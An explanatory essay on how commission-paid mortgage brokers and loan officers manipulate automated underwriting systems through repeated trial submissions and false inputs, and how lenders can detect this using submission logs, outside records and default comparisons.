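# Commission-paid intermediaries who game automated decision systems: how to detect and resist it

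## How commission-paid intermediaries feed automated decisions

Lenders, insurers and public bodies use software to decide many of the applications they receive, and much of the data comes through intermediaries, who submit applications on behalf of customers and are paid for results. An intermediary may be a mortgage broker, an insurance agent or a bank's own loan officer, who interviews the customer and types the answers into a form. The institution is the lender, insurer or public body that owns the decision system and bears the loss when a decision turns out badly. In mortgage lending, the software is called an automated underwriting system. It takes application data and returns an approval, a refusal or a referral to a person.

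Automated decision systems are vulnerable because whoever supplies the facts often has a financial stake in the decision. Most intermediaries probably report what they find, but some work out which entries turn a refusal into an approval and change them accordingly.

Australian home lending shows how much business commission-paid intermediaries can handle. Brokers arranged 81.7% of new home loans by value in the September 2026 quarter (Ell, 2026, *Mortgage broker market share hits new heights*), up from 53.9% in June 2018 (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Broker market share hits all-time peak*). They arranged 838,815 home loans during 2025 (Ell, 2026, *MFAA report lifts the lid on broking*). The brokers' trade body, the Mortgage & Finance Association of Australia (MFAA), commissioned the research behind these figures. The figures don't show how many of the loans were decided by software without a human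 underwriter.

### One application from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a lender works through 100 brokers, and its software scores every application. The lender sets the cut-off, the lowest score it approves, at 600.

| The hypothetical lender | |
|---|---|
| Brokers | 100 |
| Funded loans (loans actually paid out) | 100 per broker a year, 10,000 in all |
| Fee to the broker | 300 per funded loan, so 30,000 a year each |
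| Decision rule | approve at a score of 600 or more |
| Ordinary default rate | 2.5%, or 250 of a year's loans |

The default rate is close to the 2.49% that Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013) for consumer loans at a large European bank. The fee of 300 is a round number and is small by mortgage standards. ING (2026), an Australian bank, pays brokers 0.715% of a home loan upfront. At that rate, a broker would earn 300 on a loan of about 42,000 and 3,575 on a loan of 500,000.

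Suppose a customer wants to borrow 15,000 to buy a van. The customer tells the broker that they have a monthly income of 2,900 and debts of 14,000. The broker enters both figures, along with the rent, job and loan amount. The lender gets the account history from the customer's bank, but everything else in the file comes from the broker. The account history is source-verified data, meaning data that the institution receives directly from an employer, bank or tax office rather than through the intermediary.

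The application scores 588 and is refused. The broker sees this on the screen at once, but the customer learns of it only if the broker tells them. Each run of an application through the system is a submission, and this lender does not limit how many a broker can make. A later submission of the same application scores 604, and the lender pays 15,000 to the customer and 300 to the broker. We do not yet know what the broker changed between the two submissions.

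Suppose the customer stops paying fourteen months later, still owing 10,000. The broker keeps the 300, but the lender loses whatever it cannot recover. The customer has a damaged credit record and a debt collector to deal with.

The arrangement at the European bank came very close to this. Loan officers entered the data, saw the result, and could change an entry and score the application again. They collected a fee on each loan and had no responsibility for it afterwards. Berg and colleagues found more defaults among loans whose applications officers had scored more times.

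### Pay, inputs and feedback

Gaming becomes practical when an intermediary earns money from approvals, controls some of the inputs and gets feedback from the system.

Volume-based pay rises with the number or size of approved cases, regardless of how those cases later turn out. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a corporate experiment that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Loan originations rose by 31% and default rates by 28%. The officers had a say in approvals, and Agarwal and Ben-David attributed the bad loans to lax approval and aggressive terms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that volume-based pay makes people less careful, but weaker evidence that it leads them to enter false data.

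Few brokers are paid purely on volume. MFAA's *Why choose a broker?* says that Australian lenders usually pay an upfront commission, then a smaller "trail" commission for the life of the loan. At ING's trail rate of 0.165%, a 500,000 mortgage brings in about 825 a year, so the trail takes more than four years to match the upfront payment. A broker on those terms loses the remaining trail commission if the loan ends early.

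Institutions can also claw back a commission they have already paid if the case later proves bad. In Australian home lending, this mostly applies to loans that end early. The lender reclaims some or all of the upfront commission if the borrower discharges the loan within 18 months to two years, a rule that affects refinancing and has little to do with whether the application was true. Some contracts also cover false applications. For example, the commission policy of YBR (2024), an aggregator (a firm that links brokers to a panel of lenders), includes terms for taking back the whole upfront commission if an application was misleading or fraudulent. However, someone has to discover the problem first, and the lender still has the bad loan after recovering the commission.

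Intermediaries control some inputs more than others. Income, debts and assets are hard information, meaning facts that can be written as numbers and in principle checked, but an unchecked number counts as much in the score as a checked one. Moneysmart's *Using a mortgage broker*, a consumer guide from the Australian regulator, warns borrowers never to sign blank forms or leave details for the broker to fill in later. In the United States, Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, so it depends on data that others typed. Its *Selling Guide* names brokers and loan originators among the possible participants in mortgage fraud. The types of fraud it lists include undisclosed debts and misstated income, employment, assets and occupancy, all of which commonly reach a lender through whoever fills in the form.

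Brokers now get feedback very quickly. The small-business lender OnDeck Australia reports a median approval time of 4.2 minutes and offers a tool that gives indicative quotes in under a minute (Martin, 2026, *OnDeck broker loans jump 155% as automation speeds approvals*). That speed helps honest brokers and their clients, but it also helps anyone who wants to learn how the system reacts.

In March 2008 the Oregonian newspaper obtained a memo titled "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", which an employee of the American bank Chase had sent to mortgage brokers. Zippy was the bank's automated underwriting system. According to CBS News' *Zippy*, the memo advised brokers to overstate income, keep quiet about gifts and inflate assets. HousingWire's *It’s always the weakest link* reports that Chase dismissed the employee, who denied writing the memo. A mortgage insider writing in Calculated Risk's *More On Chase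 and the Zippy Tricks* (2008) was more troubled by the software. If it really let brokers resubmit a file repeatedly with a higher income each time, without raising an alarm, the insider argued, they would eventually learn its cut-offs.

Gaming depends more on pay and control over inputs than on feedback. Without a reward for approval, an intermediary has little reason to game the system. An intermediary who controls no inputs can still choose which customers to bring, but cannot misreport their details. A broker who gets no feedback can still lie, but will tend to exaggerate more than necessary, claiming an income of 4,000 where 3,200 would have been enough. Bigger lies are easier to catch, so delaying feedback or making it vaguer helps, but no lender can hide the final decision from the person who has to pass it on.

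### How a broker differs from an applicant

Ordinary applicants lie too. *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026) mentions a survey of 1,018 Australians in which 18% admitted using AI to create or alter paperwork for a home loan, though the head of one broker association said it could not verify the figure. But a household applies for a loan only once every few years, and learns almost nothing about how the score works from one refusal.

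A broker at the hypothetical lender places 100 funded loans a year and makes more submissions than that. If the broker needs five submissions on one file to discover that removing a small debt adds 15 points, they can use that knowledge on the next client without visibly experimenting. Such experience seems to make people choosier about what they distort. In a study of small-business lending, *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found that loan officers inflated the ratings they proposed for clients when a separate credit officer had to approve them, and that more experienced loan officers were selective about which parts of the rating they inflated.

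The broker also does not repay the loan. Applicants have some reason not to exaggerate their income, because they will have to pay the instalments. The broker does not have that reason, and the customer may not even know that the figure on the form is wrong.

Repetition also works against the broker, who has a licence and 30,000 a year in fees to lose, and who leaves a hundred files where a dishonest applicant leaves one. Reviewing a year of applications together may reveal a pattern that no single application could.

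### Coaching, correction, probing and manipulation

Return to the van, and to the jump from 588 to 604. Several quite different things could have happened between the two submissions.

The broker may have told the customer that 15,000 was too much and suggested a cheaper van and a loan of 11,000. This is honest coaching, because the application improved when the customer asked to borrow less, and the lender now carries less risk. Moneysmart describes working out what a client can afford to borrow as part of a broker's job.

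Or the broker had copied the debts from an old statement, and the customer had since paid off a car loan of 5,000. Changing 14,000 to 9,000 then corrects a wrong entry, and a letter from the car lender can prove that the loan was paid off.

Probing means submitting varied inputs to learn which ones change the decision. For example, a broker might enter an applicant's income as 3,000, then 3,100, then 3,200, to see when the refusal becomes an approval. If the broker then restores the true figure of 2,900 and accepts the refusal, no loan is made on false information, but the broker now knows roughly what income would have been approved.

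If the broker instead leaves 3,200 in the form while the payslip still shows 2,900, that is manipulation, which means changing a reported fact to get a better decision when the truth has not changed.

Correction and manipulation can look identical on screen, because in both cases a number changes in the applicant's favor after a refusal. An institution also can't simply treat resubmission as suspicious, because its own rules may require it. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires a lender to resubmit a file to Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, if the lender's checks raise the borrower's debt-to-income ratio from 35% to 40%.

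Fannie Mae handles this ambiguity by asking for evidence from outside the form. Its *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026) describes a warning that the software returns when a resubmission changes a property from an investment to the borrower's main home. The lender should then either confirm that the earlier entry was an error or get a detailed explanation for the change. Otherwise, the lender should restore the original answer and resubmit. The warning doesn't change the underwriting recommendation. As a working rule, it seems about right that anyone who changes an entry after a refusal should be able to show why the old entry was wrong.

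The Calculated Risk writer pointed out that "cheat sheet" has always been an ambiguous term, since it can mean directions for breaking the rules or for following them faster. A note telling brokers which documents a lender likes to see is harmless, unlike one telling them which box to leave empty. Plenty of informal office advice falls somewhere between the two.

Probing is ambiguous too, since lenders now give brokers quote tools for trying different inputs. One sensible test is whether the customer could choose the input that varies. Customers can choose the loan amount, repayment period and deposit, so trying different values is part of advising them. But a run of different figures for the same person's income last month needs an explanation, because the customer can't choose that figure.

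Facts that are true only briefly are even harder to judge. Suppose a customer borrows 5,000 from a brother for a week so that the bank balance looks healthy on the day of the application. The reported balance is accurate, so strictly this is not manipulation, but it doesn't reduce the lender's risk, and the lender would surely feel deceived. A broker who suggested it might call it preparation. Paying off a credit card before applying looks much the same in the file, but it is a real improvement in the customer's finances.

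### Trusting the broker part of the way

An institution that deals with brokers has to decide how much to believe them. Brokers are a good example of semi-trusted operators, which are parties that may use and instruct a system within limits, but whose statements the system should not treat as proven.

Lenders can't fully trust brokers, because a broker gains from an approval and the lender pays for a bad one. For loans on apartment buildings, Fannie Mae's *Potential Red Flags* (2026) lists as warning signs financial statements prepared by the broker and figures for the same period that differ between submissions. Neither proves fraud, but both are reasons to check where the figures came from.

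Distrusting brokers entirely works badly. An Australian lender that refused broker business would give up the channel that carries four-fifths of the market. It would also lose a check, because the broker talks to the customer and handles the paperwork before the lender does. Martin reports that the Australian broker associations tell members who suspect an altered document to pause the application, record the concern and escalate it. Data taken directly from the source would not fully replace brokers either. Christa Malkin of the aggregator AFG cautioned that such figures may be correct and still leave out much of a client's circumstances. However, about 40% of brokers' leads come from referrers, who may have shaped the customer's story before the broker heard it.

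A lender could instead keep the brokers and quietly mark down everything they report. Credit officers did something similar in the lending that Brown and colleagues studied, where they expected inflated ratings and partly reversed them. But a blanket markdown hurts honest people. If the lender cuts every stated income by 10%, a truthful broker's client with 2,900 is assessed at 2,610 and may be refused, while a client whose broker wrote 3,200 is assessed at 2,880 and accepted. Truthful brokers then lose business until they pad their figures too.

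A lender can decide how far to trust a broker separately for each fact. For the van loan, it can take the broker's word that the customer now wants 11,000, since the customer will sign for that amount. It can accept the lower debt once the car lender's letter arrives. It should get the income from the employer or the bank, and if the broker has already tried three different incomes, the lender should find out why before it pays anyone.

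## Detecting repeated trial submissions

*Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending* (Inderst, 2009) makes a respectable argument that a lender can safely pay for volume if software scores its applications. It models a bank whose loan officers find customers and give the bank their impressions of each one. Those impressions are soft information, which is difficult to put into numbers or verify. A fee per loan makes officers look harder for customers but also gives them a reason to exaggerate how good those customers are. With credit scoring, the bank no longer relies on officers' impressions. Officers only enter facts that are "hard and verifiable", so the bank can pay them per loan without making its approvals less reliable.

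A fact may be verifiable even though nobody has verified it. Inderst ruled out paying officers for each completed application because they might submit bogus ones, but assumed that the figures in genuine applications were sound. Inderst also limited the argument to commercial lending, excluding consumer loans and mortgages. Evidence from consumer lending therefore tests the general idea but does not refute the model for commercial lending.

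### A bank that kept every attempt

Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 loan officers at the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied entered 242,011 consumer loan applications. The software rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only hard information, and refused any rated worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a refusal, but they could resubmit the application. They made 442,255 submissions in total, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications were submitted only once, while one was submitted 69 times.

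Officers earned a salary plus a bonus of up to 25% of that salary, depending on how much they lent and on what terms. Getting a customer past the cut-off mattered most, because the average fee for a loan was about twenty times what an officer gained from a rating one notch better. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

The bank's official systems kept only the last submission of each application. One risk-management system archived every submission, but officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk staff had rarely used the archive. Staff checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans afterwards, but nobody checked each loan before the bank made it. The archive therefore shows what officers did when they thought only their final submission counted.

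On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, moved the cut-off from rating 14 to rating 11. It left the rating formula, the bonus scheme and the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applicants rated 12, 13 or 14 no longer qualified, so officers had to meet the same targets from a smaller pool of customers.

Before the change, applications that just passed on the first attempt, with a rating of 14, averaged 2.09 submissions, while those that just failed, with a 15, averaged 3.23. After the change, the jump moved to the new cut-off, between 11, now the last passing rating, and 12. Applications first rated 11 averaged 1.93 submissions. Those first rated 12 averaged 2.76, up from 1.93 when a 12 still passed. After adjusting for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found roughly 30% more submissions when the first attempt failed.

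That shows that officers respond to refusals, but not that they lie. An honest officer also has more reason to reread a form that the software has just refused, so honest rereading would also have shifted when the cut-off moved. Even applications with the worst possible first rating, which had almost no hope of approval, averaged about 2.4 submissions after the change, so quite a lot of the extra activity may be an ordinary reaction to refusal.

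The changed entries are more informative. Among applications that failed at first, the rating improved by an average of 0.63 notches between the first and last submissions, compared with 0.02 among those that initially passed. Almost all of the improvement came from the financial score, which combines income, living costs, assets and debts. The other four parts of the rating covered the customer's credit-bureau score, account history, existing loans and personal details such as age. These were harder for officers to change and barely moved. About 16% of the applications that failed at first eventually passed.

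Defaults are the best evidence of whether an application was corrected or manipulated. A corrected application should be at least as accurate as one that was never revised, so borrowers with the same final rating should default about equally often, however many times their applications were submitted. Here are the shares of borrowers who defaulted within twelve months.

| Loans | One or two submissions | Three or more |
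|---|---|---|
| All loans, cut-off at 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All loans, cut-off at 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating 14, cut-off at 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating 11, cut-off at 14 | 4.75% | 5.83% |
| Final rating 11, cut-off at 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The two rows for a final rating of 11 make the most useful comparison. When 11 was a comfortable pass, the gap between the columns was about one percentage point and could have been chance. Once 11 became the lowest passing rating, the gap was 2.3 points, far too large to be plausibly explained by chance. There was no reliable gap at ratings well clear of the cut-off.

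Repeated submissions predicted defaults only at the cut-off. This counts against the innocent explanation that disorganized borrowers need more attempts because their paperwork is messy, and also tend to miss payments. If that were the reason, repeated submissions would predict defaults at every rating. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating helped to predict default, but the change in rating between the first and last submissions did not, as it would have if the new entries contained real information.

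The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimated that the volume-based incentives cut the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' capital, by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread among officers, and low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. A bank in that position can't solve the problem by catching a few rogues. The paper concluded that banks and regulators must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust ways to detect misreported data.

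### Thirteen minutes on a 4,000-euro loan

One archived application shows what the official record left out. On the afternoon of 4 May 2009, a loan officer entered a request for 4,000 euros from a customer with assets of 1,800 euros and monthly costs of 1,080 euros. Those figures stayed the same throughout, and the cut-off was 11.

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
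| 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Software refuses |
| 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Software refuses |
| 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Software refuses |
| 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The small rise in income could easily be a correction, since the officer had eleven minutes to look at a payslip and the change didn't affect the rating. The changes to the debts are harder to explain that way. The officer lowered them by 13,000, to 10,000, in 32 seconds, which was enough to pass, but then turned down the approval and entered 19,000. When that failed, the officer went back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

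Berg and colleagues read the 19,000 as a correction that the officer abandoned because it led to a refusal, and call the case a particularly striking example of manipulation. Another possibility is that the officer was testing whether leaving out 4,000 of debt would work as well as leaving out 13,000. On either reading, the final figure is false. The entries are innocent only if the customer really owed 10,000 and the officer mistyped the amount twice, entering it correctly in between. This is possible, and the archive can't prove what the customer owed, but few lenders would pay out on that explanation without seeing a statement.

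An auditor using the official record would have seen only the last row, which describes an ordinary small loan to a customer who just qualified. The auditor would have had no reason to ask about the other 13,000.

### Turning the log into a check

The hypothetical lender, with its 100 brokers and cut-off of 600, can do most of this with data that already passes through its system. It first has to stop overwriting old submissions. For each one, it should store every field as the broker typed it, the time, the login, the score and whatever the broker saw on the screen. It should also record the score version and cut-off that applied, because both will change.

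The log should include abandoned applications and requests to any tool that gives indicative quotes. Otherwise a broker can test different answers in the quote tool and then submit a single application. The lender needs to group submissions by customer as well as by application number, since a broker who is refused can open a new application for the same person.

A lender can group applications by first score and compare the average number of submissions in each group. The final score is unsuitable for this because it may be the result of manipulation. Suppose the cut-off is 600, and applications that first score 600 to 609 average 1.6 submissions while those that first score 590 to 599 average 2.4. Part of that difference will come from people honestly rereading a refused application and correcting errors. To estimate how much, the lender can look at applications that first score around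 500, which contain just as many typing errors but which no small change can bring up to the cut-off. If those average 2.2 submissions, most of the difference is an ordinary reaction to refusal. An average of 1.7 would be more worrying. If the lender later raises its cut-off to 620, it can check whether the extra submissions move to just below the new cut-off, as they did at the European bank.

The lender can compare which fields change, and in which direction, after refusals and after approvals. It can set aside changes to the loan itself, such as a smaller amount, and focus on income and debts. These changes will differ even for honest brokers, because few people look for mistakes in an application that has passed. The lender can use the difference to decide which fields to examine, but it proves little about any single file.

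At the European bank, cuts to recorded debts and living costs were associated with higher defaults, while increases in income and assets were not. Berg and colleagues suggest that this was because an officer needed a document to add income but could simply leave out a debt. The estimated effects were modest. Cutting recorded monthly costs by a tenth was associated with a default rate about a quarter of a percentage point higher. A lender that asks for proof of debts but takes income on trust might well find that officers change the income figures instead.

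Reversals deserve separate attention because a correction normally changes a figure once, from wrong to right. When a broker enters three or four values for the same past fact, or returns to a value already abandoned, at least some of the entries were wrong, and someone should ask which.

Shorter gaps between submissions were also associated with more defaults at the bank, presumably because thirty seconds is too little time to call an employer or find an old statement. The estimates imply that the default rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher for loans with a minute between submissions than for loans with a day between them. But fixing a typing error takes only seconds, and the customer may be sitting across the desk with the right document, so a short gap is weak evidence of manipulation unless the entries also look odd.

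In the van application, the log might show the declared debt falling once, the next morning, with the car lender's letter attached, or it might show four different incomes entered within three minutes and the loan booked at the highest. A single, quick drop in the declared debt without a letter is harder to judge, because the log looks the same whether the new figure is true or false.

**Comparing later defaults** will be harder for a lender of this size than it was for the bank. Suppose that 600 of its 10,000 loans a year end with a score of 600 to 609, and that a quarter of those took three or more submissions. If its borrowers defaulted at the rates the bank saw at a cut-off of 11, the lender would have about 35 defaults among the 450 loans with few submissions and 15 among the other 150. Without any manipulation, the 150 would have produced about 12. Three extra defaults could easily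 be bad luck. The lender would need more than five years of loans before a gap in default rates of that size was two standard errors from zero, the usual rough test for ruling out chance.

The lender can get more from its data by pooling all the resubmitted loans and testing whether the first or the last score better predicts default. If the first score predicts better and the changes add no predictive power, then the changes, taken together, were not making the data more accurate. The lender can also look at early missed payments, which happen sooner than defaults and are more common. In the meantime, staff can use the log to choose which files to check before the lender pays out, while a false figure is still easy to correct.

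### "Working backwards" in American mortgage lending

Lenders can also be in the broker's position. In the United States, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages and lets some lenders approve loans for that insurance without its prior review. The lender enters the data, an FHA algorithm called TOTAL returns either an approval or a referral to a human underwriter, and the FHA covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Two lawsuits accused lenders of trying different inputs to find ones that would produce an approval. Both were settled, and no court decided whether the accusations were true.

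Gwen Thrower, a former underwriter at Academy Mortgage, sued the company in 2016 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Mahany Ertl, a law firm that brings such cases for whistleblowers, quotes Thrower as accusing Academy of "repeatedly running the automated underwriting system to 'work backwards'" to values that would get a loan approved. The firm says this means entering one salary after another until the software approves the loan, but its explanation isn't evidence of what Academy's staff entered.

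In *United States of America et al v. Academy Mortgage Corporation* (2018), Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Academy's request to dismiss the case. That ruling decided only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. The government then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that pursuing it was not worth the resources, and Chen refused that request too.

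Academy paid $38.5 million to settle the case, of which Thrower received about $11.5 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Academy Mortgage Corporation Agrees to Pay $38.5 Million to Settle False Claims* describes the claims as allegations only, with no determination of liability. It mentions disregard of FHA rules and false certifications but not working backwards, so the size of the payment doesn't show how strong that accusation was. Academy called the settlement a business decision to avoid further costs, according to National Mortgage News' *Academy Mortgage settles False Claims Act case for $38.5M*. The two sides were still disputing Thrower's legal fees this year, when an appeals court reversed an $8.7 million award (Bloomberg Law's *Academy Mortgage Whistleblower Loses $8.7 Million Legal Award* (2026)).

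The case against Quicken Loans came closer to a ruling on probing itself. In *United States Files Lawsuit Alleging that Quicken Loans Improperly Originated and Underwrote*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused the company of submitting claims for hundreds of improperly underwritten loans between 2007 and 2011. It also alleged that employees entered "hypothetical data" to find the lowest income or assets that TOTAL would accept.

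In one alleged case, an employee used made-up figures to learn how much money a borrower needed to have, and saw that the borrower had less. The employee then waited until payday, when the account was fullest, to verify the bank balance.

In *United States of America v. Quicken Loans Inc* (2017), Judge Mark Goldsmith of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed this part of the case and let most of the rest continue. The government had relied on a 2005 FHA letter, which said that lenders need not rescore a loan after minor changes to income, cash reserves, or tax and insurance payments, but must not use this tolerance to willfully manipulate those inputs to obtain an approval. Goldsmith found no allegation that the employee had manipulated any of these inputs. The government also had not alleged that the balance was untrue when the employee entered it, or pointed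 to a rule against waiting for payday.

The decision concerned what the government had written in its complaint, and it does not mean that the FHA allowed probing. Even so, a broker rule that requires data to be true, complete and accurate may not cover someone who experiments with false figures and then submits a true one from the day it looks best. An institution that objects to these experiments should explicitly ban them for every field and state which practice runs it allows.

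Quicken settled in June 2019 for $32.5 million. It did not admit liability, and the government did not concede that its claims were unfounded, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Final Civil Action* (2019). MBA NewsLink's *Quicken, HUD Settle Lawsuit* reports that $7 million of the settlement was interest and that Goldsmith closed the case with no findings against the company. Quicken's vice chairman, Bill Emerson, called the claims "absolutely bogus" in HousingWire's *Quicken Loans Vice Chairman Bill Emerson*.

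Rules about resubmission mostly exist to keep the data current. According to the government in the Quicken case, the FHA required lenders to resubmit a loan when they learned of materially different information. Fannie Mae sometimes requires this too. Counting submissions alone would therefore penalize careful lenders. Fannie Mae's red-flag warning is better targeted because it responds to a particular change in one direction.

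Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which own the big American systems, are well placed to do more of this. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, economists at Rice University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that lenders put around two thirds of US mortgage originations in 2023 through one of the two companies' automated systems. A borrower refused by one lender may apply to another, this time with a higher income. Neither lender would see the change in its own log, but the company that runs the system could if both lenders use it.

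### Brokers who know the score, or know about the log

Counting submissions works best for detecting brokers who are still learning which entries affect the decision. A broker who already knows may submit only once per client.

The bank's data give some support to this worry. Loans from officers who had made many submissions over the previous three months defaulted more often, even after controlling for the number of submissions on the loan itself. Berg and colleagues took this as a sign that experienced officers manipulate more efficiently and need fewer attempts. That's plausible, but the same officers also used slightly more submissions per application, which doesn't fit well with needing fewer. The measure also reflects recent activity more than years in the job, and a high count could come from heavy probing. The data therefore suggest that busy officers had worse loans, but don't establish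 whether skill was the reason.

A second worry is that the bank's officers mostly didn't know about the archive, so they had no reason to disguise a first attempt. Berg and colleagues found no unusual cluster of first ratings just on the passing side of the cut-off. Brokers who know that the lender counts attempts would probably rehearse elsewhere, such as in a spreadsheet that imitates the score or under a colleague's login. Capping the number of attempts could have the same effect. Lenders also can't rely on scrutiny alone to produce honest entries, judging by the inflated ratings that Brown and colleagues found.

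A lender that already has an archive of old submissions should analyze it before telling anyone, because it is probably the only record the lender will ever have of how brokers behave when they don't expect scrutiny. After that, there is a good case for telling brokers about the log, since some will stop probing once they know that someone may ask about it. The lender should then watch for a decline in repeated submissions while first scores begin to cluster just above 600. If that happens, brokers are probably experimenting where the lender can't see, and it will have to compare the figures with records that the brokers did not supply.

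## Detecting false inputs with outside records and score distributions

Berg and colleagues could study abandoned attempts only because one system at the European bank happened to keep them. A lender without such records can't see that a debt of 14,000 became 9,000 between two submissions. It can still check whether the customer really owed 9,000 if someone other than the broker has a record of the debt. It can also check whether suspiciously many applications have final scores just past the cut-off.

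### Matching loan files to outside records

Much of the evidence comes from American mortgages made in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders sold many of these loans to investment banks, which bundled them into securities for pension funds, insurers and other investors. The investors had to rely on the description they received of each loan, much as a lender relies on a broker's form. Researchers later compared those descriptions with records from credit bureaus and county offices.

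Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, looked for hidden second loans. Suppose a buyer borrows 80% of a home's price on the main mortgage and the other 20% through a second loan secured on the same home. The buyer has put in no money, but if the loan description leaves out the second loan, they appear to have put in a fifth of the price. The researchers matched loan descriptions to the borrowers' files at the credit bureau Equifax. They flagged a loan if its description showed no second loan but the bureau listed one that began at the same time.

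More than 7% of the mortgages reported as having no second loan on the home did have one, or 13.6% under a broader definition. For these mortgages, the files understated the borrower's debt by an average of about 20% of the home's value. The borrowers defaulted about 70% more often than similar borrowers without a second loan.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, used different records and checked more facts. They linked 3,143,755 mortgages from 2002 to 2007 to county property records and to a computer estimate of each home's value. Strauss (2016), in a digest with the same title, describes three checks. A second loan counted as hidden if county records showed it was made on the same day as the main mortgage. A borrower who claimed to live in the home was suspect if the county sent the tax bill to a different, non-business address. An appraisal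 generally counted as overstated if it was 5% above the computer's estimate, though the detailed default estimates used a stricter 20% threshold.

| Misreported fact | Outside record | How common | Link to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden second loan (Piskorski and colleagues) | Credit bureau file | 7% to 13.6% of loans reported as having none | About 70% higher default rate |
| Hidden second loan (Griffin and Maturana) | County record of a loan on the same day | 13.4% of loans reported as having none | 97% more likely |
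| Borrower doesn't live in the home (Griffin and Maturana) | Address for the tax bill | 7.7% of loans marked owner-occupied | 8% more likely |
| Appraisal too high (Griffin and Maturana) | Computer valuation | 44.9% of loans | 34% more likely |

About 48% of the loans failed at least one of Griffin and Maturana's checks, and misreporting was associated with a 51% higher likelihood of delinquency (missed payments).

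Misreporting was about as common on loans that required full documentation as on loans that required little. A payslip doesn't show whether a borrower has a second mortgage or who will live in the house. Asking for more paperwork protects a lender only against misreporting of the facts that the paperwork covers.

### Mismatches without a lie

Most of that 48% comes from the appraisal check, the check I would trust least if I had to defend the figure in court.

 

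In the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), economists at the Boston and Atlanta Federal Reserve Banks responded to an earlier draft. They compared an appraiser and a computer model to two people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, who will often disagree even when both are honest.

Honest disagreement alone should put about as many appraisals below the computer's estimate as above it. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 60% were above it and that appraisals were 5% higher on average. So appraisals did lean upwards, but many of the flagged ones were probably ordinary differences of opinion. The link to default doesn't show that appraisers lied, because a home worth less than its appraisal gives the lender less security whether the appraiser lied or guessed badly.

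Credit bureau files contain errors too. The Fed economists pointed out that in the data Piskorski and colleagues used, cases where the investors' file showed a second loan and the bureau's did not were as common as the reverse. A seller has no obvious reason to invent a debt, so these cases give a rough idea of how often the two records disagree without deception.

Piskorski and colleagues also looked for the hidden second loans in the registry of deeds, which records legal claims on property, and found almost all of them there. For second loans, this is a good answer to the fair objection against relying on the bureau alone. Random matching errors would also be unlikely to pick out borrowers who default 70% more often.

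Suppose the hypothetical lender runs a small version of this test by picking 300 applications at random and getting a credit bureau file for each. In 24 cases the form omits a debt that the bureau lists, and in 9 cases it includes one that the bureau doesn't list. If the records err equally often in both directions, about 9 of the 24 omissions are noise, which leaves 15, or 5% of the sample. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%.

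The assumption of equal errors is also doubtful. If the bureau misses real debts more often than it lists false ones, subtracting 9 removes too much. The lender should therefore get a statement for each of the 24 debts before accusing anyone. It should also decide in advance how large a difference counts, since a payslip for 2,925 is little reason to doubt a stated income of 2,900. It should pick the files at random, because a sample of suspicious files can't show how common the problem is.

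### Working out who changed the figure

A mismatch is evidence that a figure is probably wrong, but it doesn't show who is responsible. Griffin and Maturana looked for clues in the interest rates. According to Strauss, borrowers with hidden second loans paid similar rates to borrowers who had disclosed theirs, which suggests that the lenders knew about the hidden loans and charged for them. Borrowers who falsely claimed to live in the home paid less than people who admitted to buying a second home. This suggests that the buyers misled the lenders, since a lender who knew the truth would presumably have charged more.

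Interest rates are weaker evidence of what lenders knew about second loans than they seem. Piskorski and colleagues found that lenders charged only slightly more when a second loan was hidden, and much less than they charged on comparable loans when it was honestly disclosed. The two studies' findings on interest rates therefore conflict.

Piskorski and colleagues found better evidence by comparing what investors received with the internal database of a large subprime lender, one that specialized in riskier borrowers. In almost every case the lender had known about the second loan, which means the borrower had not hidden it and the information disappeared somewhere between the lender and the investors.

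The same bank had also usually made both loans. Piskorski and colleagues put the share at virtually all of the hidden second loans, and Griffin and Maturana put it at two thirds. Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, concludes that the investment banks knowingly misreported the loans. Griffin's firm has consulted on such cases for the US Department of Justice and private parties, which is a possible conflict of interest, although the internal database supports much of the conclusion.

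Deceiving investors can't be the whole explanation. Yavas and Zhu's *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages* found that more than 40% of second loans were underreported, among mortgages that banks kept as well as those they sold. That figure is a share of second loans, while the 7% to 14% above is a share of mortgages that reported none. About a third of the sold mortgages had a second loan, so the 40% works out at roughly 16% of the mortgages that reported none. A bank gains nothing by deceiving itself about loans it keeps, so some of these omissions may have come from poor records or from people earlier in the chain.

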